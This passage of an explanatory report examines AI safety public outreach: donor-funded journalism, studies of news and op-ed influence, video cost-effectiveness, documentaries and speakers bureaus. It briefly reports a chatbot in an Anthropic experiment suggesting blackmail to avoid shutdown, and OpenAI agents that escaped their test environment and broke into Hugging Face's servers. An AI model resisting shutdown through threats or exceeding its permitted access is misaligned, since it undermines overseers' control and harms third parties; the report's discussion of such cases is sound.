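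Several of Tarbell's donors are central to the AI safety field. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute, along with family foundations and individuals. Tarbell says its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner found that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

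Tarbell publishes Transformer, the online magazine that has argued that the AI safety movement needs ordinary people and has reported on the industry's political spending. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and claims editorial independence from all its donors. The magazine's reporting may be sound, but some of the groups it covers when it discusses the safety movement's strategy share its funders.

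### The quarrel over funded reporters

A Tarbell fellow wrote *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* for NBC News in October 2025. OpenAI had sent subpoenas, or legal demands for information, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and saw them as intimidation.

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about a story whose reporter was paid by Tarbell, because one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC then added a disclosure to the article. It should have disclosed the connection from the start, because readers had good reason to want to know about it, even if every fact in the story was right.

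Other critics object to the whole programme. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but it gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, all of which reporters without outside funding also cover. It also noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any reporter a reason to write them.

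A stronger point in the same article is that a donor who pays for one reporter in a shrinking newsroom can change the balance of its coverage without requesting any stories. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, replied that a strict firewall separates the funding from the fellows' work and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He said it was telling that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the owner of The Verge told Tani that the fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Some of the fellows' stories have been positive about AI, and others have criticised Anthropic, the developer with the closest ties to the safety field.

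The firewall is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories, and critics have produced no evidence that they do. But before fellows reach the newsroom, Tarbell has already decided whom to select and what to teach them for ten weeks. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. In its call for applicants on a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk, it also says that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That is closer to advocacy than its stated mission of demystifying the debates around AI.

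Tarbell gives grant decisions to a panel of working journalists, which offers some protection. According to Creative Writing News, the panel includes an editor from The Wall Street Journal, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, and the editor of Transformer. Transformer is Tarbell's own publication, so its editor is less independent than the others.

Tani, a media editor, credits the fellows with newsworthy scoops but thinks editors should hesitate to accept journalists paid by an outside group that has a point of view, especially when trust in the media is at a record low. His own outlet briefly hosted a fellow, then ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work. Adding a disclosure to every article by a fellow would be easy and would address part of his concern.

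The industry has bought into the media too. In April 2026 OpenAI acquired TBPN, a daily talk show about technology, reportedly for a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars (Semafor, *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026). The show averaged around 70,000 viewers an episode and was to remain "editorially independent" (The Decoder, *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*). Even $100 million would pay for 16 Tarbell stipends a year for more than fifty years, although OpenAI also got a business with growing revenue. Anyone who distrusts Tarbell's promise of independence has at least as much reason to distrust OpenAI's, because OpenAI owns TBPN, while Tarbell's fellows answer to editors at outlets Tarbell doesn't own.

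### Whether stories start conversations

Editors choose subjects that already interest their readers. If people discuss immigration more in a week when newspapers write about it, the articles may have caused the discussion, or both may be responses to the same events. To separate these explanations, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, persuaded 48 American outlets to take part in their research, 33 of them in the main experiment. Most were small. Alcorn (2017), in *Harvard Experiment Finds Large Effects From Small News Outlets*, gives a median of 50,000 subscribers and names The Progressive and Ms. Magazine among the participants.

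For each run, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as climate, jobs or abortion. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a subject within that area and each prepared an article. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly selected one for publishing the articles. They counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks and repeated the procedure 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

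On the first day the articles raised the number of posts by 19.4%, or about 4,400. The effect faded to roughly nothing by the sixth day, after a total of 13,166 additional posts. Measured against the whole week's posts, this was an increase of 10.4%. News reports often quoted an increase of 63%, which compares a week of extra posts with the volume of one average day.

The articles led regular users to post more and also drew in new people, with about 3,300 additional people posting on the first day. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' point of view, but the articles may have prompted people who already agreed to speak up rather than changed anyone's mind.

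King and colleagues kept the articles and their publishers confidential to protect the outlets. According to Alcorn, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs a public policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, said this left questions about how widely the results apply. It is also unclear how well Twitter represented the national conversation, even at the time of the study.

The most useful finding for AI safety groups is that about three small outlets publishing together can measurably increase discussion of an issue. This is much easier to achieve than a front-page story in The New York Times, and an embargoed report can lead several outlets to publish at once. A larger paper may have a larger effect. When the Times ran a story on fracking and drinking water at a quiet moment, discussion of water quality rose by over 300% for a day, but this was a single case that the researchers selected,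 without randomisation.

The experiment probably overstates what the same effort would achieve for AI today. AI was not among the 11 areas, and the outlets wrote about subjects that they and their readers already cared about. The researchers also tended to choose quiet weeks. News about AI now appears every day, so three more articles would add proportionally less to the discussion, and a group would have to time them carefully to be noticed.

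### What readers learn from the news

People can learn something from an article without posting about it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Readers who agreed to take part saw a copy of the site's home page to which the researchers had added a short true or false item. In the crime experiment, the true item reported that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false one reported that it had risen. As soon as a reader tried to move on, the researchers asked a few questions, then corrected any false information.

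Of those who saw the true item in the news section, 68.5% knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. But the items had almost no effect on readers' attitudes or the policies they supported. The experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results.

The experiments are a reasonable warning to AI safety groups that a news story may teach people that an AI system failed a safety test without changing whether they want the government to act. But the experiments were unlikely to change attitudes, because readers saw only a few sentences and some of the questions had little to do with what they had read. For example, someone can learn that crime has fallen across Germany and still feel unsafe walking home in the dark.

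### Whether opinion articles change minds

Coppock and colleagues found that reading an op-ed can change people's opinions for at least a month. They recruited 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 2,181 people they called elites, including journalists, congressional staff, academics and bankers. Each person read one real op-ed or none, then answered questions about policy. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on the Amtrak railway, climate change, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street, but the elites did not get the one on climate.

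On average, the op-eds moved opinion by 0.52 standard deviations among general participants and 0.28 among elites, according to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The researchers also set a cutoff at the middle of the answers from people who had read no op-ed, so that 50% of them counted as agreeing with the author. About 70% of general participants who had read the op-ed counted as agreeing. Among elites, the gain was 12 percentage points. The researchers chose this measure after planning the study, and the gains were smaller when they used a lower cutoff.

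Ten days later, about half the effect remained, and among the general participants it had hardly shrunk further after thirty days (the elites were not contacted a third time). The researchers suggest that an op-ed first works partly by bringing certain considerations to mind, an effect that fades, and partly by giving readers information, which they retain. The delay also makes it less likely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they did not see the article again before the later surveys. Democrats moved less than Republicans, as one would expect with libertarian articles, but in the same direction.

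Two of the authors worked at the Cato Institute, which paid the participants, and Cato scholars wrote four of the five op-eds. The institute agreed in advance that the authors could publish whatever they found. Still, because Cato places hundreds of op-eds a year, it would be good to see an independent team repeat the experiment.

The researchers also estimated the cost of changing one mind by dividing the cost of an op-ed by the number of readers it persuades. In the best case, an article costs $5,000 and persuades 20% of 400,000 readers, or about 6 cents per person persuaded. If it costs $50,000 and persuades 10% of 200,000 readers, the cost is $2.50 per person. These figures use the effect immediately after reading. If about half of that effect fades within ten days, a lasting change costs roughly twice as much.

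The real cost is probably higher still. Participants were given the article to read, while newspaper readers skip pieces that look dull or disagreeable. The estimate of 400,000 readers also rests mainly on national newspapers and on a guess that a quarter of those who read the opinion section read any given op-ed. Even a successful article would change national opinion very little. The researchers estimate that it might reach 0.2% of American adults and change the minds of a tenth of them, which would move the national figure by 0.02 percentage points.

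The effect could be larger or smaller for an op-ed about AI. Most people have thought less about superintelligence than about taxes, so a good argument might move them further, or they might find talk of extinction too strange to take seriously. Experiments with AI news items are a better guide here. Persuasion may also be the wrong goal if campaigners mainly need people to pay more attention to the issue. King and colleagues measured discussion, which is closer to attention, but it died down within a week, so campaigners would have to keep producing stories.

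The results for elites may matter more to a group that wants a particular law. Only about 7% of the people the researchers emailed completed the survey, so those who did may have been unusually open to new arguments. But they included the kind of people who draft bills and brief legislators, and some changed their minds after reading for a few minutes. A safety group with one article to place might therefore do better to choose a newspaper that the relevant committee's staff read over the one with the most subscribers.

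## What do online videos, films, books and advertisements achieve for their cost?

A group that makes its own video can choose the argument, evidence and title without having to persuade an editor to run it, but it must pay for production and compete for attention with everything else online. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one video it paid for on another channel drew 1.6 million.

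### Building an audience or borrowing one

Specialist channels build their own audience. Robert Miles has explained technical AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Rational Animations turns similar arguments into animated films. Drew Spartz's channel, Species, covered news from AI companies before moving towards stories about how an AI might take over the world. AI in Context, which 80,000 Hours launched in 2025, makes long, cinematic videos presented by Aric Floyd. Its first video covered *AI 2027*, a scenario in which forecasters imagine a race to superintelligence, and its second covered what happened when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

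Creators' budgets differ greatly. For *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) asked creators what their work had cost, including the value of unpaid time. (GiveWell evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar.) Spartz put the total for his channel at about $200,000, half of it for a year of his own time. Rational Animations reported about $4.4 million in grants.

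A group can instead pay an established creator to make a video about AI. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. The sponsor gets an audience that already trusts the presenter, but the presenter may not share the sponsor's views, as Green does not share ControlAI's.

Other groups train creators. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of their output in that time be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes TikTok videos about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many belong to the African diaspora, so she can reach people who might never come across a specialist channel. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme, on which it said it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

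Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a looser experiment in July 2026. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free in Berkeley for a month. They had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most established organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, partly funded the experiment. If everyone had stayed to the end, they would have made more than 1,800 videos.

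Many of those videos may not have mentioned AI, because the organisers told participants to be silly and make whatever they liked. The organisers wanted participants to win the trust of their own audiences, and hoped to have famous friends to "call on" in future. This is a reasonable way to avoid producing 60 identical campaigners, but it makes the programme very hard to judge, because even a month of joke videos could turn out to be a success, and the organisers might not know for years.

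### A book, a film, an advertising campaign and a petition

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, takes much more of its audience's time than a short video. Abramovitch estimates that a book takes about 1,000 minutes to read, which is high for one of ordinary length. On that estimate, 84,000 people would have to finish the book to match the total time viewers have spent on the AI in Context video about *AI 2027*. Sales figures alone would miss part of the book's influence, because other channels also use it as material. Lens Academy built a course around it, and Green interviewed one of its authors.

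*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas in March 2026. In it, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts whether he should be afraid of AI. WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026) reports that a producer's first 80 or so emails to people in the industry got six replies. The team interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the film took almost three years to reach audiences. Daniel Kwan, another producer, says in Focus Features' *the human beings who made the ai doc* that the filmmakers wanted to introduce the topic clearly to people "where they live". The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, but that figure doesn't measure how many people watched the 90-minute film.

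The Future of Life Institute paid for a more conventional campaign, an $8 million series of American advertisements that ask viewers to support regulation (Combs 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). One 60-second advertisement asks whether the next generation will still have human friends, teachers and first dates. Another tells workers that their hands built America. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, supports the campaign. The two advertisements appeal to worries about children and work, which are more familiar than extinction. They may win support for regulation without teaching anyone why a superintelligence could be dangerous.

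Team Human, which launched on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, uses creators' existing audiences on a much larger scale. Popular YouTubers asked their followers to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown in AI development through international agreements. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) names Spartz among the founders and reports that creators received no payment for joining, although the Center separately sponsors some videos about AI safety.

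The campaign advertises a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists Mark Rober with 83.1 million, over a quarter of that total, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt with 25.6 million. Someone who subscribes to both channels is counted twice, and subscribing to a channel does not mean supporting its petition. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the campaign would collect about 300,000 signatures.

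The number of signatures will therefore be a much better measure. The form asks for a postal code so the campaign can send each signature to the signer's representative, and the Center plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. But lawmakers won't be able to tell what worries the people who signed. Even the creators gave different reasons: one wants to protect the environment, another wants to fight misinformation, and a third mentioned the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July.

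### The price of a minute

To compare channels, Abramovitch and Chen use the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. They then adjust for who is watching and what the video tells them:

**Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

Qa is the value of the audience. A person chosen at random from the world scores 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Qf is fidelity, meaning how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The standard is an average video by Miles, so if you would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of his, the other video scores 0.5. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor most wants people to hear. A donor who wants viewers to change career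 might give 0.5 to a video that urges a pause in AI development, and −1 to one that urges companies to go faster.

A commenter on the post applied the first half of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the calculation is:

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 = about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

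The share of the film that viewers watched and the film's cost are both guesses. The commenter assumed the share, and the $20,000 is a prize the film won, which may not match what it cost. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, thinks Shepherd spent less than that, not counting her time. If the film cost $10,000, the result would double to about 456. If viewers also watched only a sixth of the film, the result would return to 228.

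80,000 Hours measures AI in Context by its cost per hour watched. It reports $0.11 for the *AI 2027* video and $0.39 for the one on MechaHitler, including staff time. These costs work out to about 545 and 154 viewer-minutes per dollar.

| Way of getting attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar, before quality adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement during the Super Bowl | About 8 | Abramovitch and Chen, excluding production |
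| Paying to promote a video on YouTube | About 8 | Abramovitch and Chen, excluding production |
| Paying people the average world income to watch | 10 | Abramovitch and Chen, excluding production |
| AI in Context on MechaHitler | 154 | 80,000 Hours' own figures |
| *Writing Doom* | 228 | A commenter's estimate |
| AI in Context on *AI 2027* | 545 | 80,000 Hours' own figures |

Successful videos are much cheaper per minute watched than advertising because YouTube recommends them to new viewers for free. At 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, the Future of Life Institute's $8 million would buy about 64 million minutes. The *AI 2027* video got 84 million minutes for about $160,000. But people who click on a video about AI are probably interested already, while an advertisement also reaches people who would never choose to watch one. A campaign for regulation may need to reach those people, and a minute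 of their attention may be enough.

The table also leaves out failures, because the evaluations mostly cover creators who found an audience. Anyone funding a new channel has to count the ones that didn't. 80,000 Hours expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. The second cost slightly more and got 2.7 million. A donor considering another video should budget for 2.7 million views or fewer.

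### How judgement changes the ranking

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Their rating of a channel's audience can determine whether the channel reaches that range. They first estimated that Miles had 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 per dollar. They multiplied this by an overall quality factor of 12, almost entirely because of his audience, which gave a score of about 380. He would have scored about 126 with the factor of 4 that they gave Rational Animations' audience.

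The case for the 12 came from an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He says all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos, which is evidence of his influence. But Abramovitch met most of the 50 at a venue and a social event in San Francisco, and Trazzi pointed out that for years Miles was almost the only person anyone would call an AI safety YouTuber. The survey shows that Miles is famous in that circle, but it is much weaker evidence about his average viewer.

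Miles thought the estimate was far too low. He believed he had received about $300,000 rather than $1 million, and the total omitted the videos he had made for Computerphile, a popular computing channel. Both corrections together would make him more than twelve times as cost-effective as estimated. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. That is a fair principle, since a creator could spend that time on other work.

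Trazzi had a larger dispute with the authors over his TikTok clips. They estimated 18 viewer-minutes per dollar and applied a quality factor of 0.1, for a score of 1.8. Trazzi's own data showed 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, and he chose a quality factor of 1, for a score of 160. The scores differ almost ninetyfold, with a factor of about nine due to bad data and a factor of ten due to different judgements of quality. Trazzi has an interest in a high score, but nobody else had the viewing data. He also lowered his rating for fidelity after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much.

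The choice of unit also changes the ranking, mainly for Trazzi's clips. Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked ten channels by views per dollar, and the clips came first with 217, against 36 for AI in Context. When he combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, AI in Context came first and the clips fell to fifth. No other channel moved by more than one place. Dickens used the original data, including the figures that Trazzi disputes.

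Abramovitch's formula is misleading for channels that earn money, because it subtracts revenue from cost. He estimated that the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 and earned $500,000. Subtracting the revenue left a net cost of $250,000 and tripled the podcast's score. If it earned another $250,000, the formula would divide by zero. A podcast that covers its costs may be excellent, but a donor can't use this ranking to decide whether to give it more money.

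### From watching to acting

Many commenters objected that viewer-minutes measure the wrong thing. One compared them to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Viewer-minutes measure exposure more carefully than views do, but they don't measure its effects.

Abramovitch accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that donors really want people to think, change career, protest or write to the government, and he calls viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy. But he argues that longer attention makes action more likely, and asks his critics when they last acted because of a video under a minute long. He also says the rankings should not cause large shifts in funding, and Chen describes the exercise as a first step that others could correct.

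The disagreement is partly about how quickly extra minutes lose value. Dickens suspects that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, which would make short videos better than they look. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch for two minutes than 4 million watch for an hour. Abramovitch was unsure about that trade but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour. This implies he values an hour-long viewer at roughly 17 to 20 times a two-minute viewer, or a little more. Strictly counting minutes would give a ratio of 30, so even he thinks the formula somewhat overvalues long videos.

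Spartz said that a short-form view is worth 10 to 100 times less to sponsors than a view of a longer video. Sponsors want viewers to buy things, so the prices they pay reflect how much influence a creator has. This is some evidence for Abramovitch's view of short clips, although buying a product is a different kind of act from writing to a politician. A short clip may also lead viewers to longer videos, since platforms tend to recommend more videos about AI to people who have watched one.

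*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) gives the best available example of viewers taking action after watching a video. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations published a video urging people to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views but, by Trazzi's account, many fewer emails. If it led to fewer than 2,000, that was less than one email for every 700 views.

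Trazzi thinks the difference arose because Siliconversations made the email the whole point of the video. The audiences probably differed too, since followers of a small channel about AI are likely to care more than a popular channel's general viewers. He would therefore multiply views by the share of viewers who act, though he worries that this is short-sighted, because a video can also start a career change that takes years.

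The emails may have had little effect on the politicians who received them. According to the video, sending one took 17 seconds, so many were probably little more than form letters.

80,000 Hours says that at the end of 2025 it had no good data on whether its videos changed anyone's behaviour, and wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do. It guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. On that guess, matching one hour of reading with the *AI 2027* video would cost between $0.33 and $33. 80,000 Hours considers even the worst case acceptable compared with its other programmes. But the range is so wide that a donor can learn very little about the video's value from its cost of $0.11 per hour watched.

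Organisations could learn more by asking viewers questions. One commenter makes interactive videos for AI workshops and asks participants to rate the importance of the AI revolution before and after the workshop. The share who thought it comparable to the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40%. Participants could easily guess which answer the workshop favoured, and the question measured their opinion rather than their understanding. A YouTube channel could still adapt the method by giving volunteers a short quiz, which a random half would take after watching a video and the other half before.

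### Accuracy under pressure for views

The video that Spartz retitled was about an experiment by Anthropic, in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. "Murder" had some basis in a detail he found buried in the company's research paper. But the employee in the blackmail test was fictional, and a title has little room to explain that the researchers staged the situation, so only people who clicked could learn this, and only if Spartz explained it in the video.

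Creators have strong reasons to make this kind of change. YouTube lets them test several titles and thumbnails on different viewers and keep the one that works best, and 80,000 Hours considers such testing crucial to the success of its *AI 2027* video. Because the test measures only what people click on, it can't show whether a title is true. 80,000 Hours also has technical advisers approve its videos before release, a sensible precaution for any channel that tests titles this way. Even so, both its videos drew complaints of fear-mongering from some viewers.

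In October 2026 Clem Delangue criticised *AI Gone Rogue*, a Netflix documentary about OpenAI's agents breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, the company he runs. Delangue appears in the film and had spent more than two hours of filming trying to correct errors, according to Cadena 3's *Clem Delangue, CEO de Hugging Face, critica la inexactitud del documental*. He objected that the film treated the agents like conscious beings, though he agreed that it raised real risks.

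### The dispute over The AI Doc

The Associated Press article *Dueling documentaries illuminate the promise and perils of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes *The AI Doc* as an "emotional seesaw". In the film, Yudkowsky advises against having children, while the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis promises that AI will give people extraordinary powers. Roher then looks for a position between them.

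Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, agreed to take part in Roher's documentary because she thought he wanted to help viewers understand the debate. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, reject the film as hype from both extremes. They complain that Roher leaves false statements unchallenged, such as a claim that AI makes images "from scratch", when its developers trained it on huge collections of existing pictures. They also accuse him of presenting a third group of interviews as a new stage in his search, although many of the clips come from interviews already shown.

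In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a Techdirt opinion piece, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacks the film for giving too much authority to people who predict disaster. In one of her examples, the Anthropic experiment, Roher asks whether anyone taught the model to blackmail, and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, answers that it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and went through hundreds of prompts first. Both accounts could be accurate, because the researchers could have pushed the model towards blackmail without anyone having trained it to do so. But viewers needed to hear about the pressure to judge how worrying the result was.

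Her second example is weaker. Connor Leahy of ControlAI says in the film that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection already apply to AI. They do, but they mostly cover harm from using a system, and Leahy was talking about developing one. His claim is a slogan, though, and a good interviewer would have asked which rules he meant.

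The film's critics agree that Roher let people make dramatic claims without checking them, but they would not agree on how to correct the film. Weiss-Blatt thinks it exaggerates how much water data centres use, whereas Muldowney and Bender praise a rival documentary for covering the environmental damage from AI. Weiss-Blatt also thinks the film should have told viewers more about the speakers' own positions. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, comes across as a moderate and gives the film's closing call to action. His organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included AI risk messaging.

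Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, have defended the film in more general terms. Roher told the Associated Press that he stood in for "a pea-brain regular person" trying to understand what was happening. International Business Times' *'The AI Doc' Directors Call the AI Economy a Ponzi Scheme* (2026), which relays a Vanity Fair interview, quotes him as saying that people must "embrace a middle ground" between fear and optimism. This explains why he listened to both camps, but not why a team with three years and 3,300 pages of transcripts left so many claims unchallenged. In the same interview, Roher said that a "Ponzi scheme" was propping up the AI economy and that everything OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, says is calculated. The Ponzi remark does not appear in the film, where Altman could have answered it.

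## What does a speakers bureau do, and does a talk change its audience's views?

Unlike Roher's cinema audiences, people at a talk can challenge the speaker. But a talk reaches only one room at a time, and someone has to find a speaker, a venue and an audience. A speakers bureau does this by keeping a roster of speakers, preparing them and matching them with events and hosts.

### How a bureau works

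A speakers bureau starts by recruiting good speakers. National Speakers Bureau, in *Top AI & Artificial Intelligence Speakers for 2025-2026 Events*, tells clients that its team vets every speaker and that they average at least 15 years of hands-on experience in technology or AI.

Professional speakers mainly need to adapt their talk to an industry, such as healthcare or finance. Volunteers need more help, because they may never have faced a sceptical audience. The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American charity that runs free workshops, also trains librarians to answer the public's questions. Its slides for librarians, *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), list objections that library users raise: that AI is just autocomplete, that it is hype, that people can turn it off, and that talking about future risks distracts from present harm. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises anyone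 discussing extinction to begin with something the listener already cares about, such as public safety.

Mistakes in training material spread because every speaker may repeat them. One slide for librarians reads "AI is NOT software". It is meant to convey that developers train AI systems and do not write their behaviour line by line, but any programmer in the audience would object. Another slide gives 13 December 2027 as forecasters' date for the announcement of the first AGI system, but the link below it leads to a question about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower standard.

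An agent needs to know the date, subject and audience to match a speaker with a host. PepTalk's *Book AI Ethics & Governance Speakers* offers speakers on AI safety for board briefings and company events, and its booking form asks for the audience size and whether the event is online. Bureaus may also help on the day. According to *Booking an AI Keynote Speaker*, a guide from the bureau Speak About AI, the bureau's staff attend all virtual events and ask the client afterwards how the event went. The bureau learns from this whether the client was happy, but not whether the audience understood or believed the talk.

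### Talks that businesses pay for

Speakers Associates' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives typical fees for AI keynotes in 2026. Newer speakers charge $5,000 to $10,000. Established speakers, who get most of the corporate work, charge $10,000 to $25,000 and have a published book or a strong credential, such as a job at a big technology company. Former Google and OpenAI executives can charge more than $50,000. Travel often costs extra.

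A one-hour talk to 250 people costs $40 to $100 per listener if the speaker's fee is $10,000 to $25,000. That is hundreds of times the $0.11 per hour watched that 80,000 Hours spent on its most successful video. But the host pays the fee, so a safety advocate listed with a commercial speakers bureau can reach executives at no cost to any charity.

Speakers bureaus already offer a few such advocates. Speak About AI's roster, *All Speakers*, includes a talk called "Safeguarding Humanity From AI" for $20,000 to $30,000 plus travel. Its *Ethics & Policy* list has Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who speaks on existential risk. Leigh Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence Speakers* lists Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, who speaks on what happens when machines "go rogue". It also lists Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academics to warn about losing control of AI. The bureau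 advertises him for "applications of AI and robotics", so a company could book him without knowing about that warning.

Most business clients want something else. National Speakers Bureau says its clients are interested in strategy, automation and practical tools, and it promotes its roster by quoting the consulting firm McKinsey, which says leaders "are not steering fast enough". Outspoken Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Keynote Speakers* says that most AI talks leave audiences more anxious than before, and promises that its own do not. Singularity, which offers more than 300 experts for conferences and leadership retreats, stresses that they are not "academics teaching from textbooks".

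A speaker can still discuss extinction, but a bureau depends on repeat clients. If a client wanted staff to feel confident about a new AI product, an accurate but frightening talk could lose the bureau that client.

### Free talks and workshops

The AI Safety Awareness Project is the closest thing to a public speakers bureau for AI safety. Its *AI Safety Workshop Series April 27* (2025) describes free 90-minute events in several American cities and online. Each included a short talk, live demonstrations of what AI can do, and exercises in which participants forecast the future of AI. The demonstrations may be the most useful part for beginners, because they can see a capability for themselves instead of taking the speaker's word for it.

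The project finds much of its audience through organisations that people already know. By its own count, it has run more than 50 workshops with libraries for over 1,000 people, or about 20 per workshop if the two figures cover the same events. In April 2026 it held a week of workshops in Hawaii with more than ten partners. The *AI Safety Week O’ahu Events* (2026) flyer lists sessions on policy, data privacy and AI for *kūpuna* (elders). The first slide of *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026) lists job automation and AI companions before loss of control, so the project doesn't always open with extinction.

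Free speakers can be much less experienced than paid ones. IEEE's *Virtual AI Safety workshop & discussion* (2026) describes a free online event hosted by a professional body for engineers. The speaker on "The Path Towards Superintelligence" had finished his computer science degree in 2025, worked as a programmer and volunteered with the project. He may well have explained the subject clearly, but an engineer who doubted the argument could reasonably have asked for a speaker with more research experience.

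The project sums up its theory of change as "Knowledge → Opinion → Voice". *Volunteer Opportunities*, its call for volunteers under the name AI Safety Awareness Foundation, argues that effective AI policy starts with an educated constituency. The slides for librarians end with a link to a survey, but the only results in them are attendance figures.

Few AI safety groups seem to keep a roster of speakers for hosts to choose from. PauseAI relies on local volunteers, and its guide for local organisers covers planning events and arranging meetings with congressional offices. Joseph Miller, the head of PauseAI UK, gave a talk himself in Oxford. OxTalks' *PauseAI Oxford* (2025) lists the title as "Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction" and the venue as a college bar. That title was unlikely to attract many people who thought the idea absurd.

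The Center for AI Safety appointed a single national spokesperson, John Sherman, an award-winning journalist who had started a podcast about AI risk in late 2023. *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* quotes him as saying "It's time to get loud" and describes human extinction as the slaughter of "your family and everyone you know and love". One spokesperson is easier to prepare than 30 volunteers, but he can speak at only one event at a time, and a host who dislikes his tone has nobody else to choose.

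### The atomic scientists' campaign

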